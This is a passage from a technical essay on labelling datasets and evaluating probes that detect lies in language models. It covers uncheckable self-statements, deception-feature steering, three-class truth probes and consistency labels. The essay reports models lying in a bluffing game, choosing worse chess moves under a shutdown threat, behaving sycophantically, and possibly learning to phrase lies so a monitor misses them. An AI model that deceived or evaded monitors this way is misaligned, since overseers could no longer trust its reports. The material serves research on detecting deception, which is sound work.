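The last two rows are the extremes. Every other division gives a false-alarm rate between 1.8% and 10.0% and a detection rate between 70.6% and 81.6%. In general, let the test contain H honest answers and L lies, of which the probe flags h and l. Among the self-statements, it flags f and leaves g unflagged. Then

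h/(H + g) ≤ false-alarm rate ≤ (h + f)/(H + f)

l/(L + g) ≤ detection rate ≤ (l + f)/(L + f)

The false-alarm rate is highest if all the flagged self-statements and none of the unflagged ones are honest, which adds f to both the false alarms and the honest total. It is lowest if all the unflagged ones and none of the flagged ones are honest, which enlarges the honest total without adding a false alarm. The same reasoning gives the limits for the detection rate. Some statements, such as conditioned responses, may be neither honest nor lies. These belong in neither total, and the limits still hold.

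In this example, leaving the statements out could overstate the probe's performance by much more than it could understate it. The true false-alarm rate might be up to 8 points higher than the published one or up to 0.2 points lower, and the true detection rate might be up to 9.4 points lower or up to 1.6 points higher. The same labelling produces both worst cases, so both could be true at once.

A probe that rarely flags self-statements has the same problem. If it flagged only 2 of the 100, its false-alarm rate could be no higher than 11/452, or 2.4%, but its detection rate could be as low as 360/548, or 65.7%, because it might have missed 98 lies.

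A builder can narrow the limits by adding checkable examples. With 4,500 honest answers and 4,500 lies, the same flag rates and the same 100 self-statements, the false-alarm rate is at most 2.9% and the detection rate is at least 78.9%. The limits narrow only because these figures are averages over the whole test set, and self-statements are now a smaller share of it. For lies among the self-statements alone, the detection rate could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

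AUROC also has lower and upper limits, but finding them requires a search because AUROC depends on the order of all the scores. For any fixed number of honest self-statements, AUROC is lowest when those statements have the highest scores. To find the lower limit, the builder can sort the 100 statements by score, then label the top k as honest and the rest as lies for each k from 0 to 100. The lowest result is the limit. Labelling the top k as lies and the rest as honest, then taking the highest result, gives the upper limit.

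The gap could decide whether a safety claim holds. Cooney and colleagues want detectors to support statements such as "there is less than a 5% probability" that a model believes it has a certain goal. Suppose an auditor gives a reply from the invented mix a 20% chance of being a lie, and the probe doesn't flag it. With the published rates, the chance that it is a lie falls to

(0.2 × 0.20) / (0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 4.9%

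With the worst-case rates, it falls only to 7.6%. The auditor could make the claim in the first case but not in the second.

### Keeping only the lies that someone can prove

The limits above apply to items that entered the dataset without a label. Many lies never enter it, because researchers can include only lies that some method has already detected, a circularity that Cooney and colleagues point out.

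The effect on the score is easy to write down. Let v be the share of all lies that someone could prove, D_p the probe's detection rate on those, and D_u its rate on the others. The true detection rate is

v·D_p + (1 − v)·D_u

but the test measures only D_p. If v were 60%, D_p 80% and D_u 30%, the test would report 80% for a probe that catches 60% of lies. These numbers are invented, and nobody can replace them with measured ones, because counting the lies that no method can prove would require a method that proves them.

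There would be no error if the probe did equally well on both groups, but that seems unlikely. A belief that shows in the model's reasoning, translations and answers to indirect questions probably leaves a clearer trace in the activations than one that shows nowhere. Cooney and colleagues raise the related possibility that making a lie detectable by several methods also makes it easier for any one of them to detect, and they call for research on this. They also note that a careful dataset builder may have to keep only lies where the belief has surfaced in several harmless settings. Keeping only those lies makes the labels more accurate, but it also makes the sample less representative.

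Cooney and colleagues' own results include a likely case of this bias. They verified hidden beliefs by reading the models' private reasoning, and one of their detectors was a judge that read the same reasoning. On models trained to hide something, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed) was 0.82. The best of the other detectors had a median of 0.65. They attribute part of the judge's lead to their selection, because they had already removed every transcript whose reasoning did not reveal the belief. The test therefore excluded lies that a model told without writing down its belief, which would have been hard for the judge to catch.

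With uncheckable self-statements, v is zero. If any of them are lies, no test set of proven lies contains one.

### Reading a detector on the excluded statements

Some researchers have nevertheless used tools for detecting deception to find out whether models believe their denials of experience. In the best-known attempt, Berg and colleagues changed the activations of Llama 3.3 70B instead of scoring them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. Each feature tends to be active on a certain kind of text and has a short label, often written by another language model.

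Berg and colleagues selected features with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "tactical deception and misdirection methods", along with some about role-play. They gave the model the prompt that tells it to attend to its own focusing, let it respond, and then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?", with an instruction to answer honestly. In each trial, they picked two to four of the features at random and either suppressed or amplified them while the model wrote. They ran 50 trials in each condition. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and 16% with them amplified.

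If these features make a model dishonest, suppressing them should make it say what it believes, and its usual denials would be lies. Berg and colleagues suggest that models may be role-playing when they deny experience. To check that the features relate to honesty in general, they applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's answers were truthful 44% of the time under suppression and 20% under amplification, and suppression produced more truthful answers in 28 of the 29 categories the researchers could compare.

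This is evidence that the features affect accuracy, but weaker evidence about lying. The comparison is between suppression and amplification, so the gap could come entirely from amplification making the answers worse. TruthfulQA also doesn't separate lies from mistakes, since a model may believe a misconception it repeats. The grader, another language model, had to label each answer either truthful or deceptive, so an honest mistake counted as deception.

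The 96% could have several other explanations. One is that developers train models to deny consciousness, and suppressing the features may have weakened that training without revealing any belief. To test this, Berg and colleagues repeated the steering after prompts about Roman history, after prompts about consciousness as a topic, and with no preparation. The model never claimed experience in any of these cases. They also tried violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, where training discourages certain replies. With the features suppressed, average ratings for harmful content stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale of 1 to 5. These results make a general weakening of training unlikely, but they don't rule out a narrower one, because a model could learn to deny consciousness from different examples than those that teach it to refuse harmful requests. Berg and colleagues accept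 that the training may have been partly undone.

Steering might also make a model say "yes" more often, whatever the question. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested this while investigating whether models notice when researchers insert a concept into their activations. Steering made the model somewhat more willing to agree with unusual claims about itself, though less so with impossible ones, such as having hands. On unrelated questions with absurd content, "yes" answers peaked at 12% to 16%. That is far below 96%, and a general bias towards "yes" should also have appeared under Berg and colleagues' control prompts, so such a bias could explain at most a small part of their result.

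Alternatively, steering may move the model towards human-sounding opinions in general. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers either removed part of the effect of safety training from three models or steered them towards claims of consciousness. Both interventions raised the models' agreement with all 13 survey items on supernatural beliefs, without significantly changing their accuracy on reasoning tests. It would be odd to say that these models had become more honest. Berg and colleagues steered different features, and the TruthfulQA result is evidence against a general drift towards popular beliefs, but asking the supernatural questions under their steering would be a simple way to test this explanation.

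Šekrst prefers an explanation that Berg and colleagues list among their limitations. The model may take its talk of experience from human self-descriptions in its training text, without registering this as a performance. Role-play features would then play no part in the claims, and suppressing them would leave the claims intact. That explains the high rate of claims under suppression, but not why amplification brings the denials back. In one reply under amplification, the model calls itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it describes its words as a fabrication. These replies read like text about deception, so the features may partly represent deception as a topic. Pushing a model towards that topic could lead it to call its own awareness fake, whatever it believes.

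### When a feature's label says "deception"

The argument from steering depends on the features working as labelled. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda*, using lies that anyone can check. They adapted *Secret Hitler*, a party game in which players hide their team. A prewritten transcript places the model in the sixth round as the secret leader of one side, and the other players demand that it reveal its loyalty. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth and may win if it lies. All 38 models lied at least once. The prompt states the model's role, so there is no doubt that these answers were false.

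DeLeeuw and colleagues then steered Llama 3.3 70B with features from the interpretability company Goodfire. Berg and colleagues had used the same model and supplier. In this version the teams were Snails and Slugs, and the model, as the Slugmaster, kept claiming to be a Snail even with deception-related features turned down to their minimum. One of these was "tactical deception and misdirection methods", a label that also appears in Berg and colleagues' set. Turning it up made no difference either. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering worked.

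In a second model, from Google's Gemma family, most features with deception labels were not even active during such lies. Those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most cases, and only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

These findings weaken the inference from Berg and colleagues' experiment. If suppressing a feature doesn't stop a known lie, a change in the model's answer under suppression is poor evidence that the original answer was a lie. But DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their main text describes the steering trials without giving lie rates. They also seem to have adjusted features one at a time, while Berg and colleagues adjusted several together. And a false claim in a bluffing game may differ internally from other lies.

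*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller model. The researchers identified 112 deception features by hand and selected the ten that recurred most often, each in 55% to 95% of the prompts they evaluated. Suppressing those ten made every deceptive response non-deceptive. Features that recur across deceptive prompts may control lying better than features found by searching for a label. But amplifying the ten features also made half of the deceptive responses non-deceptive, and it made 21% of the non-deceptive ones deceptive. Since both suppressing and amplifying the features can stop a lie, some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model.

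Kaiser and Enderby's classifiers add a further difficulty because their results point in the opposite direction from Berg and colleagues' experiment. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that denials of sentience are untruthful, and the models they covered include Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model Berg and colleagues steered. However, Kaiser and Enderby asked their questions directly, whereas the steering had its effect only after the prompt about attending to focus. Both methods had passed a check on questions with known answers before being applied to the excluded class, so passing such a check isn't a reason to prefer one over the other. Kaiser and Enderby regard the two approaches as addressing different questions and suggest combining them. Running the classifiers while steering the features, for instance, would show whether both methods respond to the same thing inside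 the model, but not whether that thing is honesty.

### A gap that builders can declare

The argument for leaving the statements out is that this adds no false labels, so guesses about machine feelings don't shift the probe's direction. The probe may still extrapolate badly to self-statements.

Exclusion is also easy to document and to reverse. A builder can publish the removed statements, with the reason for removing each one and the probe's score on it. Anyone can then compute the limits at any threshold. If researchers later find a way to test some of these statements, they can label them and rerun the evaluation. Forced labels are harder to undo, especially if they came from marking every ordinary assistant reply as honest, because someone would first have to find the self-statements among the replies.

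The scores matter most to whoever runs the probe. Suppose the invented probe monitors 10,000 replies a day, all of them harmless, and 500 contain an uncheckable self-statement. At the published 2% false-alarm rate, the operator would expect 200 alarms. The other 9,500 replies would produce 190, but the 500 with self-statements would produce another 200 because the probe flags 40% of them. More than half of the 390 alarms would come from a class excluded from the published test. An operator who knew about the 40% rate could set those alarms aside or send them to a human reviewer. Unless someone adds such a rule, the probe will still score self-statements even though the dataset excludes them.

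Leaving out self-statements, and saying so, does little harm if the probe's purpose is to catch false claims about code, finance or history. Cooney and colleagues also describe a modest use for lie detectors, as one auditing tool among several, where a moderate signal is enough. Exclusion is a poor fit for an audit of whether the model means it when it says "I only want to help", because the builder has removed that kind of statement from the dataset.

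## Adding a third label

A third label keeps uncheckable self-statements in the dataset without classifying them as honest or as lies. The builder trains the probe on examples of these statements as a separate class, so that it can output "neither" when a model says it has no feelings. But the probe will learn whatever those examples have in common, which may be their subject rather than the fact that they can't be checked.

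### What "neither" means in sAwMIL

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) introduces sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. It is a truth probe, but it also bears on deception, because an assertion that contradicts the model's own knowledge fits the belief-based definition of a lie. "Neither" would cover assertions that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts.

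The definitions use the support for a statement φ and its negation ¬φ in K, which stands for everything the model learned in training. The thresholds are ζ and ξ.

true: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ

false: P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ

neither: P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

With both thresholds at 0.7, a statement with support of 0.8 is true. A statement is neither if it and its negation each have support of 0.1, or if each has support of 0.5, so the definition gives the same label whether a model has no information about the subject or evenly split information. A two-class probe can represent the even split as a score midway between true and false, but it can't represent support of 0.1 on both sides, because in a two-class setup, support of 0.1 for a statement implies support of 0.9 for its negation.

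Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad labeled statements by their source rather than by measuring these probabilities. They took true and false statements from databases of cities, medicines and English words. For the "neither" statements, they used software to learn the letter patterns of real names and generate new ones, then removed any that existed. One result was "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago." No model can have learned anything about Staakess, so this label is fairly safe. The true and false labels are less safe, since a small model may not have learned anything about some of the medicines in the database.

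### Training the probe

Many probes use only the last token of a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that the signal may appear earlier and fade, so sAwMIL uses all the tokens. It treats each statement as a bag of tokens with a single label, and training must identify which tokens the label applies to. Training has three stages, which are easiest to follow for one class, such as "true".

The first stage trains a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. Every token in a statement that isn't true counts as a negative example. In a true statement, the classifier assumes only that at least one token is positive. If one of n tokens should score +1 and the others −1, their average is

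(2 − n)/n

so a true statement of ten tokens needs an average score of only −0.8.

In the second stage, the method uses this classifier to score every token of the true statements. It labels a token positive if its score is in the top fraction of these scores, which the researchers set in advance, and if it belongs to the part of the statement that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part is "Latvia", because the words before it are not yet true or false. All other tokens are labeled negative. The third stage trains an ordinary support vector machine on these labels, ignoring which statement each token came from.

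The researchers repeat this for "false" and "neither", which gives three probes, each separating one class from the other two. They then rescale each probe's score g_k and convert the three results into probabilities with a softmax:

z_k = α_k g_k + β_k

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither)]

For example, rescaled scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither become probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

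Anyone training sAwMIL on self-statements would have to mark where each claim is complete. This is easy for "I have no feelings" but much harder for a typical paragraph of disclaimers, which may contain a denial of feelings, an acknowledgment that the question is open, and then another denial.

### Deciding when to abstain

A probability of 0.67 may or may not be enough to call a statement true. sAwMIL settles this with conformal prediction, a procedure that compares each new case with a set of labelled calibration examples. For every possible label y, it computes how badly that label fits:

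misfit(y) = [1 − (p_y − highest probability among the other labels)] / 2

In the example, the misfit is 0.285 for "true", 0.715 for "neither" and 0.79 for "false". For each label, the procedure counts how many calibration examples fit their own correct labels at least as badly. Suppose there are 99 calibration examples, of which 40 have a misfit of at least 0.285, 6 of at least 0.715 and 4 of at least 0.79. Adding 1 to each count and to the total gives shares of 41%, 7% and 5%. The procedure keeps every label whose share exceeds 10%, so here it keeps only "true". If 14 calibration examples had a misfit of at least 0.715, the share for "neither" would be 15%, and the procedure would keep that label too. The probe abstains unless exactly one label remains.

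The procedure guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new statements come from the same mix as the calibration examples. If self-statements made up 5% of the mix, the sets could be wrong about all of them and the guarantee would still hold. Nobody could detect these errors from the calibration data, because checking the sets requires correct labels.

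### A class of its own, or no decision

An easier way to get a third answer is to train an ordinary two-class probe, add conformal prediction and treat every abstention as "neither". This requires no examples of the third class. But it works only if statements that are neither true nor false get unusual scores, and nothing about a linear probe ensures that they will.

In the two-number example from earlier sections, honest answers averaged (1, 1), lies averaged (3, 1) and the direction was (2, 0). A response at (3, 9) is unlike anything in the training data, but it scores 6, the same as an average lie, because the direction ignores the second number. The probe would classify both as lies with the same confidence. A third class has its own direction, which can use the second number.

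Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the two approaches on 16 open models released in 2024, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each. Their datasets contain 7,252 statements about cities, 6,903 about medicines and 8,500 about words. They used about a quarter of each dataset for testing. They scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 16 models. Both probes read the last token.

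| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to classify the statement | 0.00 to 0.82 | 0.02 to 0.52 | −0.06 to 0.35 |
| Difference of means, with abstention as "neither" | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| sAwMIL | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.93 |

The two-class probes often classified "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence. At one layer of Llama 3 8B, most statements about invented cities had scores in the difference-of-means probe's high-confidence ranges.

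sAwMIL had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on "neither" statements and the two-class probes did not. A simpler three-class probe, trained only on last tokens, came close to sAwMIL when applied to the last token, so much of sAwMIL's lead probably comes from having examples of the third class. The sAwMIL scores in the table also seem to leave out the statements on which it abstained. Over all test statements, its averages were 0.963 for cities, 0.790 for medicines and 0.868 for words, still well above the two-class averages.

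Leaving out abstentions makes a bigger difference when a probe is tested on a new subject. For a sAwMIL probe trained on cities, the average score on medicines and words rose from 0.63 with every statement counted to 0.82 with abstentions left out. The average rose from 0.76 to 0.88 for probes trained on medicines, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for those trained on words.

A three-class probe can also be run so that it never abstains. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, applied sAwMIL to 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters and assigned each statement to the class with the highest probability. They read "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended belief. Under this rule, a statement can count as a belief with a probability barely above one third. That is suitable for studying how beliefs hold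 up beside one another, but an auditor who wants to accuse a model of lying needs stronger evidence.

### Truth and falsehood as separate directions

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the directions used by their "true" and "false" probes. The directions were not exact opposites (a cosine similarity of −1), as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one scale. They computed an effective rank of 1.93, where a single scale would give a value near 1 and two unrelated directions would give 2. They conclude that models represent truth and falsehood as related but distinct.

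Part of this result may come from how the probes were trained. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and "neither" statements (0, 1), so that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of the first number. A probe that subtracts the average of the other two classes would use the direction (1.5, −0.5) for "true" and (−1.5, −0.5) for "false". Their cosine similarity is −0.8 rather than −1, because both directions also point away from "neither". Even so, a statement that scores low on a "true" probe doesn't necessarily score high on a "false" one, so deception probes shouldn't treat missing signs of honesty as evidence of a lie.

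To test whether models use these directions, the researchers shifted activations along them just before a statement's final words. They then measured whether the probability of the correct ending changed more than that of a random one. With sAwMIL's "true" direction, it changed significantly more in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 24 for the difference-of-means direction. The researchers did not run this test on the "neither" direction. A classifier can therefore read the third class from the activations, but there is no evidence yet that the models use it.

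### From invented cities to trained denials

None of these datasets contains a statement by a model about itself. The most important difference here between the "neither" items and trained self-descriptions is familiarity. Staakess does not appear in a model's training data, while "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" appears so often that it is among the most familiar sentences the model produces.

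A probe trained on invented names may detect little more than unfamiliarity. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements stand in for missing knowledge, and that researchers should check whether these statements also represent ambiguous or context-dependent facts. The P-StaT experiments on relabelling give some reason for doubt, since familiar fiction and invented names disturbed probes to different degrees. If the third class measures unfamiliarity, the probe will label "I have no feelings" true or false instead of giving it the third label, which was meant for such sentences.

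The definition of "neither" leads to the same conclusion. The label depends on whether what the model has learned supports a statement, and training gave the denial "I have no feelings" a great deal of support. By that standard, the right label could well be "true", whether or not the model has feelings. A builder who labels it "neither" is recording that people don't know the answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier probes for treating human labels as if they described the model's knowledge, and this label would be another example.

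### When the third class becomes a topic

A builder could avoid the problem of unfamiliarity by filling the third class with uncheckable self-statements. But then the assistant would be talking about itself in nearly every example in that class and in hardly any from the other two. A classifier could separate the third class from the others almost perfectly by detecting that topic.

In the two-number example, the second number again stands for the assistant register, and uncheckable self-statements average (1, 5). If the three groups are equally large and each probe's direction is its own group's average minus the average of the other two groups, the probe for the third class has the direction (−1, 4) and the lie probe has (2, −2).

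| Response | Activations | Third-class score | Lie score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest answer | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary lie | (3, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| Uncheckable self-statement | (1, 5) | 19 | −8 |
| Checkable lie about the self | (3, 5) | 17 | −4 |

The last row could be a model's false claim that it doesn't know an answer. This claim gets nearly the same third-class score as "I have no feelings" and scores as less deceptive on the lie probe than an ordinary honest answer. It would almost certainly end up in the third class, even though the model is lying and a researcher could prove it.

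The usual way of reporting results can hide this. Imagine a test with 50 checkable lies about the self. The probe puts 30 of them in the third class, and of the remaining 20 it labels 18 as lies and 2 as honest. Among the cases it decided, it caught 18 of 20, or 90%. Among all the lies, it caught 18 of 50, or 36%. In general,

overall detection = (1 − t) × detection among decided cases

where t is the share of lies that go to the third class. A builder could raise the 90% figure by sending more of the difficult lies there.

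Sending everything in the third class to a human reviewer would help only a little. If the same monitor also put 470 uncheckable self-statements in that class, the reviewer would have to find 30 lies among 500 replies written in the same style. Letting the third class pass would be worse, because a developer who trained a model to avoid alarms from this probe could end up teaching it to phrase its lies as statements about itself.

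The builder can weaken the shortcut by balancing the dataset so that topic no longer predicts the class. As with forced labels, the builder can add checkable self-statements to the honest and lie classes. The third class can also include statements unrelated to assistants, such as claims about invented cities. To test whether this worked, the builder should report how many checkable lies and how many checkable honest self-statements the probe assigns to the third class.

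Leaving a whole subject out of training would also help, as when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained on cities and tested on medicines. For example, one could train a probe on statements about feelings and test it on statements about sincerity. If it fails to put "I only want to help" in the third class, it has probably learned to recognise talk of feelings.

Balancing can't remove the problem entirely, because whether researchers have a test for a statement depends on its subject. They can test what a model knows but not what it feels. This difference comes from their methods, and the model's activations may not reflect it. With invented cities, the label reflects a fact about the model itself, that the name wasn't in its training data, which a probe could detect.

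### Who decides that a statement is uncheckable

Whether the third label applies depends on what the person labeling can check. An outsider may be unable to check "I have no secret objective" when someone with the training records can. Two careful dataset builders could therefore give the same sentence from the same model different labels, each correct given what that builder could check.

Large datasets usually use a language model to do this sorting. Having the tested model do it is unpromising, because in the study of invented names, models that had to choose between true, false and neither tended to overuse one answer, and small changes to the instructions sometimes changed their scores a lot.

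In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked a closely related question about AI agents that must follow written rules. Some conditions in a rule can be checked by a fixed procedure, such as whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months. Others need judgement, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. Rhodes had Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B sort 832 conditions into these two kinds. On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa between 0.92 and 0.99 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement). On text from the EU AI Act and from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

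No model was consistently the most cautious. GPT-4o labeled 41 of the 231 conditions from the regulatory texts as checkable, while Llama labeled 145. On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, GPT-4o labeled more as checkable than Llama did, 62 to 48. The labels also depended on wording. When Rhodes rephrased borderline conditions without changing their meaning, Opus changed 33% of its labels and GPT-4o 44%, compared with 5% and 7% on control items.

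Stricter instructions can reduce disagreement between models without making their shared answers reliable, so a dataset builder who measured only agreement could wrongly judge the instructions a success. Rhodes tested instructions with a decision procedure and worked examples, and disagreement fell by 30.9 percentage points on the EU AI Act and by 19.6 on FINRA. But on the 71 conditions where the models newly agreed, they were right only 57.7% of the time, while always answering "checkable" would have been right 74.6% of the time. When Rhodes replaced the worked examples with others that were equally correct, the models newly agreed on a partly different set of conditions and were right 75.9% of the time.

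These results concern verifiers for agents, and nobody in the study sorted self-statements. A language model supplied the correct answers for the regulatory texts, so the accuracy figures are approximate, although agreement was similarly low on 53 rules that a human had sorted. Self-statements could be easier to sort, since many, such as "I am Qwen", are clear cases. They could also be harder, because a model that judges "I have no feelings" has usually been trained to say the same thing about itself, and several judges with that training may agree because of it, whether or not a test exists.

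Rhodes found something like this on the credit agent's rules, where the four models tended to make the same mistake. When all four called a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time on the regulatory texts but 83% of the time on the credit agent's rules. Some of those rules mentioned data fields with names like "customer_consent_logged", which sound easy to look up. But the agent fills in that field itself, so looking it up shows only what the agent claims. A self-statement can mislead a judge in the same way. "I had no doubts about this answer" may look checkable if the model keeps notes on its doubts, but the notes are another self-report.

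Rhodes's solution uses agreement between models only to nominate conditions. A program then has to carry out the check and pass several tests, one of which requires it to read data the agent cannot write. This procedure rejected five of the seven mistakes that the models had unanimously accepted, but it also rejected many conditions that were fine. The share of checks that did not need a judge fell from 56.2% to 27.4%.

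A dataset builder can apply the same principle without the software. Before labeling a self-statement checkable, they should write down the test and try it on a few examples. If they can't think of a test, they should label the statement as having no known test as of that date. This is slower than asking a model, but readers can dispute a named test, and a researcher who later invents a better one will know which labels to revisit.

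### One label for three different gaps

The label "neither" can mean that the question has no true-or-false answer, that the labeller lacks a fact someone else could find out, or that the model has no belief about it. A single third label combines these cases, although we should expect different probe results for each.

The mixture is most harmful when the model knows the fact but the labeller doesn't. A model with a planted goal may know that "I have no secret objective" is false. In that case its denial is a lie, and its activations may look like those of other lies. If an outsider labels the denial "neither", the probe learns to treat a lie as uncertainty. Honest denials from ordinary models get the same label, so the probe also learns to ignore the difference between honest and dishonest denials.

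Separate codes would prevent this. The builder records why each statement has no ordinary label and decides later which codes to use for training.

| Code | Example | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|
| No accepted answer | "I have no feelings" | Give it a class of its own, or keep it for testing |
| Labeller lacks access | "I have no secret objective", judged by an outsider | Leave it out of training until someone with access can label it |
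| No stable belief | A claim that the model affirms or denies depending on the wording | Train the third class on it |

A statement can have more than one code. For "I have no feelings", there may be no accepted answer and the model may have no stable belief, and nobody knows for certain which problem comes first.

Suppose that 100 statements have the third label, 40 of them because the labeller lacked access. The developer later opens its training records, which show that 28 of the 40 were honest and 12 were lies. If each label has a code for the reason it was given, the builder can relabel those 40 in an afternoon and retrain the probe. Without codes, someone has to go through all 100 to find them, and until then the probe is learning from 12 lies marked "neither". A builder who doesn't need the codes can merge them into one class, but splitting a merged class means labelling the statements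 again.

Scores should also be reported separately for each code. A probe that recognises the third class 85% of the time might identify every statement about feelings but miss most of those with no stable belief behind them, which would suggest it had learned to detect talk of feelings.

The code for "no stable belief" comes closest to what sAwMIL detects in statements about invented cities, because both concern what the model lacks rather than what people can check. It is also the only one of the three codes that a dataset builder can establish from the model's answers alone, by asking the same question in several wordings and checking whether the answer stays the same.

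## Labelling by consistency with other answers and with behaviour

Asking a question in several wordings shows whether a model has a stable answer. Researchers can also use this kind of comparison to label statements, counting a statement as honest if it agrees with something else the model says or does, and as a lie if it doesn't. Consistency labels are attractive for self-statements because researchers can assign them without knowing the truth.

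Researchers can compare a model's self-statement with its answer to the same question without any pressure to lie, with its answers to related questions, or with its behaviour on a task. How strongly a mismatch suggests lying depends on which comparison they use.

### The same question with and without pressure

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. Then they asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play, and treated a conflicting answer as a candidate lie. They used a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" to check whether the model would stick to the conflicting answer. Finally, GPT-5 reviewed the candidates, with access to the correct answers and other background information,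 and removed borderline cases.

One of their 12 settings uses chess. A prompt tells the model that it plays at a rating above 1800, and the model finds the move that leads to mate in two. Another prompt gives its recent performance as 1160 and threatens shutdown and deletion if its rating passes 1200. The model then picks a different move and repeats it when asked to reconsider. The dataset labels this a lie, which is a natural reading, but the second prompt also describes a weaker player, and a model imitating one would choose a worse move without hiding anything.

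GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the original labels, which came from simple signals such as a drop in performance under pressure. The two labelling methods differed most on sycophancy and on self-sycophancy, in which a model favours a message because it appears to be the model's own. For self-sycophancy, 46% of the labels were unstable under review. GPT-5's labels are also uncertain. Hopkins and colleagues compared them with a human annotator's on only about ten examples per category, and agreement ranged from 100% for sycophancy to 60% for deception in games. They write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

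The judge's instructions are to prefer "not lie" when a claim lacks support but no evidence contradicts it. This helps keep guesses out of the lie class, but it would also mean labelling a self-statement such as "I have no feelings" as honest by default, since no evidence contradicts it.

Comparing the two answers doesn't help here, because a model trained to deny feelings in every setting gives matching answers. More thorough training on the denial makes the method label it honest more reliably.

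### Answers that change without a lie

Models choose their words partly at random, so two answers to one question can differ for no reason. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and that a hint from the user has no effect on it. The chance of a correct neutral answer followed by a wrong answer after the hint is

0.8 × 0.2 = 16%

A rule that treats every such change as sycophancy would label 16% of the pairs as lies. Hopkins and colleagues saw in their own data that hints sometimes changed answers at random, towards or away from the user's view, but the original labels counted every change towards the user's view as sycophantic.

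In the invented case, changes from wrong to correct also occur 16% of the time. A researcher can use these changes away from the hint to estimate how many changes towards it are due to chance. This estimate corrects the overall rate of sycophancy, but it doesn't show which examples are mislabelled, and a probe needs a label for each example. Asking each question many times under both conditions is better. If the model is right in all ten neutral trials and wrong in all ten trials with the hint, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

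Even a reliable change in answer may not be a lie, because the second prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues, for example, told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini normally identifies itself correctly, so a consistency label would mark "I am Qwen" as a lie. The statement is false, but under a belief-based definition it is a lie only if Gemini believed it was not Qwen.

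Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. It almost always returned to its real identity when the system prompt came from MASK, a benchmark of scenarios that put pressure on models to contradict their beliefs. It rarely did so when the prompt simply stated that it was Qwen. Getting it to drop that claim took extensive questioning with convincing evidence, or contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", the request to stop role-playing worked. Gemini also did not hold on to obviously fictional or implausible identities in the same way. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself.

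They considered whether Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, and they take the "pretend" version as evidence against this. That control is useful but not decisive, because an obedient model would stop pretending when told to, whereas "You are Qwen" mentions no pretence to stop. On either explanation, "lie" is a doubtful label for "I am Qwen".

A researcher can also change a model's belief while trying to measure it. Cooney and colleagues discuss prefills, where the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply. They consider a neutral prefill such as "The answer is" fairly safe, but one that contains part of the answer may create the belief it was supposed to reveal.

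### Agreement between related questions

Comparing a neutral answer with a pressured one assumes that the neutral answer is honest. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* because a model might also deceive when nothing in the prompt encourages it. They instead use the Contact Searching Question, a logic puzzle with easy and hard versions.

In each puzzle, the model is given a list of who can contact whom and must work out whether one person can reach another. The names are randomly generated so that the model can't rely on anything it learned in training. Contact runs in one direction and passes along a chain, and the model must not assume any contact that the facts and rules don't provide.

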